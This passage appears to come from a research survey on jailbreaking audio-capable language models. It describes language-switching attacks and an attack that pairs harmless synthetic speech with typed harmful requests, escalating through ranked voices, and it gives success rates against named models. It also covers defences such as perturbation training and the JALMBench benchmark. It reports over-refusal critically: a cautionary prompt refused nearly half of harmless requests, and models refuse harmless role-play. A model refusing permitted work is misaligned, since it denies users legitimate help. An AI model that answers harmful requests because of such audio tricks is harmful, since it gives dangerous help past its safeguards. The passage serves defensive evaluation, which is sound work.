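Acoustic augmentation cannot defend against jailbreaks that switch languages. Handling them requires training the backbone on harmful requests and refusals in each language, which is ordinary safety training with more data.

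Synthetic voices may also represent real ones poorly. Cheng and colleagues' edited requests all start from synthesized speech. They note that realistic variation in rhythm, speed and pronunciation is still difficult to reproduce, and they plan to add natural recordings. A model trained on a synthesized accent could remain vulnerable to people who speak with that accent.

### Harmless speech beside a typed request

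In some attacks, the audio contains nothing harmful. In *Acoustic Interference*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) typed a harmful request and attached a recording of a harmless sentence, such as "I need you to help me with this immediately". They generated 5,000 voice samples with Bark, a public speech synthesizer, selected a varied subset, and ranked those voices by how often a model hearing them answered requests that usually failed as text alone.

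The attacker first sends the typed request alone. In the main test, this request was a jailbreak text already generated by another method. If the model refuses, the attacker adds the recordings one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The table shows success rates in percent for two of the ten models tested.

| Audio added to the typed request | Qwen2.5-Omni | GPT-4o-Audio |
|---|---|---|
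| None | 51.0 | 56.1 |
| Ordinary synthetic speech | 85.2 | 71.1 |
| 30 lowest-ranked voices | 98.0 | 67.5 |
| 30 highest-ranked voices | 100 | 75.6 |

The attack also raised the success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 34.5% to 93.1%. Ordinary synthetic speech produced most of the gain in both models in the table, so using speech at all mattered more than the choice of voice. Some of the gain may come from repetition, because every added recording gives the attacker another try.

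A robust encoder has nothing to correct here because the recording really is a person asking for help. The effect also seems to arise deep inside the model. When Wang and colleagues compared internal features with and without the recording, the features barely moved away from refusal in the early layers but moved a lot in the late layers. Copying the late layers' usual activity back would not be practical in a deployed product, but augmentation might be. A developer could pair typed harmful requests with many harmless recordings and train the model to refuse every combination.

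Such training would have to cover added speech, which doesn't always help the attacker. In an early experiment by Wang and colleagues, it made weak jailbreak texts more successful but the strongest ones less successful. They think the speech interferes with the model's processing rather than adding a harmful instruction.

### The apparent counterexample of Rebellion

Rebellion trains with perturbations and cut the success of rephrased harmful requests from about half to zero. It applies the perturbations inside the model, not to the sound, and trains the model to give responses that include reasoning about safety. This changed how the backbone handles requests, so the result doesn't contradict the argument that the failure occurs in the backbone.

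The result does show that training against perturbations can help against attacks on meaning. A change in wording shifts the backbone's internal features, much as a change in sound can, and training against such shifts can apparently help against both.

It's less clear how far Rebellion's success extends. Subtle rewording is a milder attack than role-play or a nested story, so a model that withstands rewording may still fail on those. Huang and colleagues also did not measure over-refusal. This matters because the cautionary prompt in the ten-model comparison stopped most harmful stories but also led to refusals of nearly half of all harmless requests.

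A better test would pair each harmful story with a harmless one in the same form. The bookshop's assistant should refuse when a customer asks it to play the detective and name the novel's murderer, but agree to play the detective in a mystery the customer has just invented. A model that refuses both requests has learned to avoid role-play rather than to keep the murderer's identity secret.

### Whether clearer hearing helps safety training carry over

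A robust encoder could still help indirectly. Safety training on text should apply best when speech reaches the backbone in a form that resembles text. If noise or an unfamiliar accent makes the features less like those of clear speech, a better encoder might restore the refusals the model gives to written requests.

*JALMBench*, presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, contains 245,355 audio samples (more than 1,000 hours) and 11,316 text samples. It supports twelve models and eight attacks, four from text jailbreaks and four that originate in audio. Safety training on text transferred only partially to speech, though it generalized more robustly in models that interleave audio and text. Safety therefore depends on how a model learns to connect audio with text, as well as on how clearly it encodes the audio. General-purpose moderation tools improved safety only slightly.

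On its own, a robust encoder can at best make speech as safe as text. That would be a real gain for plain requests that the model refuses in writing, but figures from Yu and colleagues suggest that it might help little with stories. If each model treated spoken stories like typed ones, the attack success rate would fall from 57.9% to 44.4% for GPT-4o Realtime and from 88.7% to 86.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

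For Qwen2.5-Omni, the attack success rate would rise from 84.6% to 98.9%. Yu and colleagues found that only 13.1% of the failed spoken attacks on this model ended in refusals. In the rest, the model stopped too early, repeated the same sentences, or both. They suggest that small variations in the sound destabilize a model of this size, although they didn't test this by changing the encoder. If they are right, unreliable audio processing was accidentally protecting the model, and a more robust encoder would remove that protection. A developer who installs one should therefore repeat the tests with spoken stories, because these attacks could succeed more often.
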